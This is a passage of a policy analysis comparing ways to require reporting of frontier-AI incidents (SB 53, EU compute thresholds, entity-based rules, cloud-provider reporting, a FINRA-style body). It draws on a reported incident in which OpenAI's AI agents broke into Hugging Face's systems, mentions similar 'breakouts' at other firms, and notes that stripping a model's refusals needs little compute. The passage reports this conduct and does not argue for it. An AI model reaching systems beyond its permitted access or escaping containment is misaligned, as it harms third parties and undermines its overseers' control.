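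California sued OpenAI under state public nuisance and unfair competition laws, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem every major developer has found. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes the attorney general's claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". A lawsuit can force a company to hand over records, but California filed this one four months after the break-in.

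### Widening the duty to report incidents

Arnold and Llerena propose requiring companies to report events that could change what the government or the public believes about AI risk, such as unexpected behaviour, advanced hacking ability or a security failure. Companies could send a brief notice first and the details once they had dealt with the problem. Regulators could revise the list of reportable events and open investigations.

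The emergency office responds that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". A very broad reporting duty could overwhelm officials with minor cases. Arnold and Llerena also suggest periodic reports that group small incidents, which would reduce that problem.

Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI itself had asked California to strengthen SB 53. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* notes that Anthropic and Meta had disclosed similar breakouts, which did not trigger the law either.

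State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the Hugging Face incident. That bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required yearly outside audits, and an auditor might have asked about the irregularities in May. Illinois has since passed the first American law to require outside safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). Audits don't depend on how an incident is defined, but an auditor who visits once a year can easily miss problems that last only a few weeks.

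### Models that another firm has modified

Many developers publish their models' weights, and other firms train the models further. If every such firm counted as the model's developer, thousands of small companies would have to file reports. But a rule that exempted them all would let a firm make a published model much more capable without reporting it.

The European Commission's 2025 guidelines set a cutoff between these extremes. A firm that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the result if the modification takes more than one-third of the compute used to train the original. The guidelines present this cutoff as an indication that a change is significant, not as an absolute rule.

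Suppose a developer publishes a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU's threshold for systemic risk. One-third of the model's training compute is 10^25 operations.

| Firm | Compute used to modify the model | Share of the original | Does the firm become a provider? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hospital software company | 3 × 10^22 | 0.1% | No |
| A start-up building a coding model | 6 × 10^24 | 20% | No |
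| A rival developer | 1.2 × 10^25 | 40% | Yes |

The rival would have to notify the Commission within two weeks and meet the other duties for systemic-risk models, including reporting serious incidents. A firm that becomes the provider of a smaller model, one whose original training and modification compute total less than 10^25, has only the lighter duties, and only for its own changes. If a firm can't find out or estimate the original compute, it uses one-third of the legal threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 for a systemic-risk model.

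The cutoff is one-third of the compute used to train the original model, so it is higher for models trained with more compute. A firm could add 9 × 10^25 operations to a model trained with 3 × 10^26 and stay below the cutoff, even though the addition is nine times the amount that creates a presumption of systemic risk in a new model. Three firms could also modify the same model in turn, each adding 30 percent of the original compute. The final model would have received almost twice the original compute, and none of the three would have become its provider.

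The amount of extra training is also a poor guide to the danger it adds. Removing a model's trained refusals or teaching it a narrow dangerous skill takes very little computation compared with the original training. The Commission can still classify an unusually capable modified model as a systemic risk, but only if it knows the model exists.

SB 53 counts the original training and any later fine-tuning toward a model's total compute, so a modified version of a model above 10^26 operations is generally still a frontier model. But the law defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations to train such a model. If a firm adds 8 × 10^25 operations to someone else's model of 2 × 10^26, the result is a frontier model of 2.8 × 10^26, but the firm does not seem to be a frontier developer. On that reading, it would not have to publish anything or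 report incidents. In the EU, the firm would be a provider because it added 40 percent to the model's original compute.

The original developer does not fill this reporting gap. It must report releases of substantially modified versions of its own model and critical safety incidents involving its own frontier models. But it may never hear of an incident involving an altered copy that another company runs on its own computers.

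### Developers below the revenue line

California's SB 53 divides frontier developers by revenue. A developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Smaller developers have to report much less. Illinois's SB 315 also uses a $500 million threshold.

| Report under SB 53 | Revenue of $500 million or less | Revenue above $500 million | When |
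|---|---|---|---|
| Basic facts about a model, such as its uses and restrictions | Yes | Yes | By the day of release |
| Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments and outside testing | No | Yes | By the day of release |
| Safety framework | No | Yes | Reviewed yearly; important changes published within 30 days |
| Summary of any assessment of internal use | No | Yes | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
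| Critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk |

An earlier version of the bill used only a compute threshold. A California State Assembly committee then added a revenue threshold of $100 million to avoid burdening start-ups, and lawmakers later raised it to $500 million. In the final law's findings, lawmakers concede that smaller companies' models may one day pose a catastrophic risk and that the state may then need further legislation. They deliberately excluded these companies, much as Congress excluded family offices from the Advisers Act.

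Revenue is a reasonable measure of what an established business can afford to spend on paperwork. It is less suitable for AI start-ups, which can spend billions of dollars of investors' money before they sell anything. At the prices Jack Clark estimated for 2024, a start-up that had raised $2 billion could pay for 10^26 operations at least 20 times over. If it had no revenue, it would have to publish only the basic facts about its model.

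The test also lags a developer's growth. A developer with revenue of $300 million in 2026 and $2 billion in 2027 would not count as large until January 2028. Silicon Valley Bank similarly avoided an early stress test because its category depended on its past size.

The rule on affiliates makes deliberate avoidance harder, because a laboratory owned by a big technology company has to add its parent's revenue to its own. A laboratory does not have to add the revenue of an investor with a minority stake and no control, however much money that investor has put in.

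An analysis by the California Legislature describes fines of up to $1 million per violation for a large developer that fails to file a required document, makes a prohibited statement or breaks its own framework, but mentions no comparable fine for smaller developers. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of that revenue.

### Reporting by company

Both the compute test and the rules on release depend on identifying a particular model. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would base duties on the company instead. Under their illustrative threshold, the law would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development last year, or plans to this year.

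A covered company would report at regular intervals on major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in anything it was training, storing or using. It would also report big decisions between those dates. Regulators would not need to decide when an altered model becomes a new one, and the reports would cover unreleased models as well as released ones. They could also include risks not tied to a single model, such as poor protection of research secrets or a disloyal employee.

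Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a company that uses a model above the compute threshold to discover a much more efficient design, then uses that design to train a second model below the threshold. The second model might be more capable than the first. A law based on compute would need a special rule to cover it, while a company-level law would already do so.

Companies might try to stay under a spending threshold by splitting their spending among several legal entities. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one, and that so few companies work at the frontier that any attempt would be obvious. They are probably right about splitting, but a developer could more easily relabel some research as product engineering, much as companies near the $75 million float threshold classified more of their shares as belonging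 to insiders.

They concede that their approach could miss dangerous models built by companies well behind the leaders. They have no good answer to that, but suggest investing heavily in making essential services harder to attack.

Their test would cover internal deployment well. It would also cover a start-up that has no revenue but spends $1.5 billion on research, even though SB 53 does not count such a start-up as large. It would leave out a firm that spent $30 million modifying a published model.

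Ball and Ramakrishnan cite American financial regulation as a precedent for regulating AI at the company level, because one failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. Archegos is a reason for caution, because the rules for advisers and private funds left out family offices like it. A company-level AI law would have the same weakness if its definition left out an unusual kind of developer, such as a trading firm or a foreign laboratory.

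SB 53 already takes this approach in part, because a large developer that trains one model above 10^26 operations takes on duties that cover its wider conduct. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe such a mixture as a sensible intermediate step.

### Reporting by compute providers

Under counterparty reporting, one party to a transaction reports on the other. Banks reported their swap trades with Archegos even though Archegos had no duty to file, and a cloud company could similarly report a customer that rented enough chips to train a very large model. SB 53 requires reports from developers, not from the companies that rent chips to them.

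In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training large models that could help with cyberattacks. In September 2024 it proposed regular reports from developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and from owners of very large computing clusters. It had finalised neither rule when President Trump revoked the executive order behind them in January 2025. The department could still finalise the customer verification requirement, which also rested on a 2021 order that remained in force, but this would not apply to an American developer such as OpenAI.

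California's SB 1047, which was vetoed, would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify any customer buying enough computing power to train a covered model and to assess whether the customer intended to train one. Members of both parties in Congress have introduced a draft bill, the Great American AI Act, that would require risk disclosures for leading models, according to the Washington Examiner's *Fears rise about models breaking containment following OpenAI hack into Hugging Face*.

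A cloud company knows how many chips a customer rents and for how long. At top speed, 100,000 Nvidia A100 chips perform 10^26 operations in a little over five weeks. That rental could be used for one training run, ten separate runs of 10^25 operations each, or answering users' questions with a model trained elsewhere. The provider usually can't tell which without looking at the customer's work, and the customer has good commercial reasons to refuse.

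A developer could also divide a project among providers. If it ran 4 × 10^25 operations at each of three companies, the total would be 1.2 × 10^26, but each company would see only its own share, which is below the 10^26 threshold. Archegos's banks likewise saw only their own dealings with the firm, not its total positions. A regulator could add up the providers' reports only if providers had to file well below the threshold and identified the customer in the same way.

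Provider reports would help most with developers that regulators don't already know about. A start-up with no revenue or a firm modifying a published model would appear in the reports if it rented enough chips. The reports would have revealed much less about OpenAI's test, because regulators already knew that the company used huge amounts of computing, and chip rentals would not have shown what its agents were doing.

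### An industry body under government supervision

FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, is a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American securities brokers under SEC supervision. It has more than 3,000 member firms, which must belong to it to do business, and industry fees fund its $1.3 billion budget.

Thomas (2026) proposes in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* that Congress create a similar body for AI. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes every major American developer except xAI, would write the rules, and a new federal agency would approve them. Membership would be mandatory. Small changes, such as an updated test, could take effect immediately, and the agency could reverse them later.

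In his example, a developer's new model scores above a set level on a test of biological risk. The developer must then run further tests and send the body the results before releasing the model. If it releases the model without doing so, the body can suspend the model and fine the developer.

Thomas argues that such a body could hire experts at market pay and update its rules much faster than Congress. Companies would also lose less by being careful, because competitors would have to follow the same rules. Its main advantage for reporting would be inspection. Examiners with access to a developer's records could have asked OpenAI about the irregular activity in May without first deciding whether it met a definition.

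The proposal still needs a rule for who has to join. Thomas suggests that the rule could use compute, revenue and research spending, but these measures already leave out smaller developers. FINRA has a similar limit, since it supervises brokers but not the family offices that trade with them.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, supports drawing on outside expertise but objects to copying FINRA. If one private body could keep a company's model off the market, it would be exercising government power. The Constitution generally allows that only if public officials supervise the body and companies can appeal. Supervision and appeals take time, and speed was one of the main reasons for using a private body.

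Cato cites FINRA's history as evidence. In 1934 Congress left stock exchanges largely to govern themselves, with the SEC able to step in if needed. In 1975 it gave the SEC much more control, after experience showed that self-regulation left gaps. More recently, at an early stage of a case brought by the broker Alpine Securities, a federal appeals court concluded that FINRA probably could not use a fast procedure to expel a member before the SEC reviewed the decision.

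Cato would divide the work among several specialised private bodies. A body for cyber risks might answer to the federal cybersecurity agency, and one for biological risks to the health department. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office, would set common minimum standards and decide which models were covered. The government would either make any decision to force disclosure, impose penalties or block a release, or have to review it promptly.

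The objection is strong against a body that can stop releases, but weaker against one that mainly inspects companies and develops tests, which Cato would also allow private bodies to do. Cato's own plan could divide information among different bodies. For example, the Hugging Face break-in was both a cyberattack and a loss of control, and it is not obvious which body would have received the report. American swap reporting is similarly divided between the SEC and the CFTC.

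### Where the comparison with finance fails

If ten banks each report a $3 billion swap position in one stock for the same client, a regulator can add them to get $30 billion and calculate that a 10 percent fall in the stock would cost the client $3 billion. Regulators can't use training compute this way. Two models trained with 5 × 10^25 operations each are not equivalent to one trained with 10^26, and no formula converts operations into expected harm. A complete list of training runs would show which developers to examine first, but not how much danger they had created.

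Compute also gives regulators no direct way to reduce the risk. A bank worried about a client's swaps can demand more margin, but a model would be no safer if a cloud provider demanded a deposit.

A cloud provider also has less reason to look closely at its customers than Credit Suisse had. Credit Suisse stood to lose billions if Archegos defaulted, and it still ignored its own limits. The cloud provider gets paid for the chips whether or not the model later causes harm, and most of that harm would fall on other people. It might file accurate reports because the law required them, but it would gain little from asking further questions.

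Both parties to a swap have a record of the trade, so a regulator can check one against the other. A developer that rents chips also has a counterparty with usage records, although these are less informative, while a developer that owns its chips has no counterparty. Google, for instance, trains models on its own chips in its own data centres, so a rule for cloud providers would reveal nothing about that work unless Google had to report on itself. A regulator could compare such a report with chip sales or electricity use, but these only show how much a data centre could compute and can't confirm what it was used for.

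In the Hugging Face case, the victim had the best outside record. Hugging Face had logs of what the agents did on its systems, and it disclosed the break-in before OpenAI had publicly accepted responsibility. Requiring companies to report attacks by AI agents would therefore be a form of counterparty reporting that does not depend on who owns the chips. It would work only when an agent reached someone else's systems and the victim noticed. If a model misbehaved entirely inside its developer's network, only the developer would have a record.
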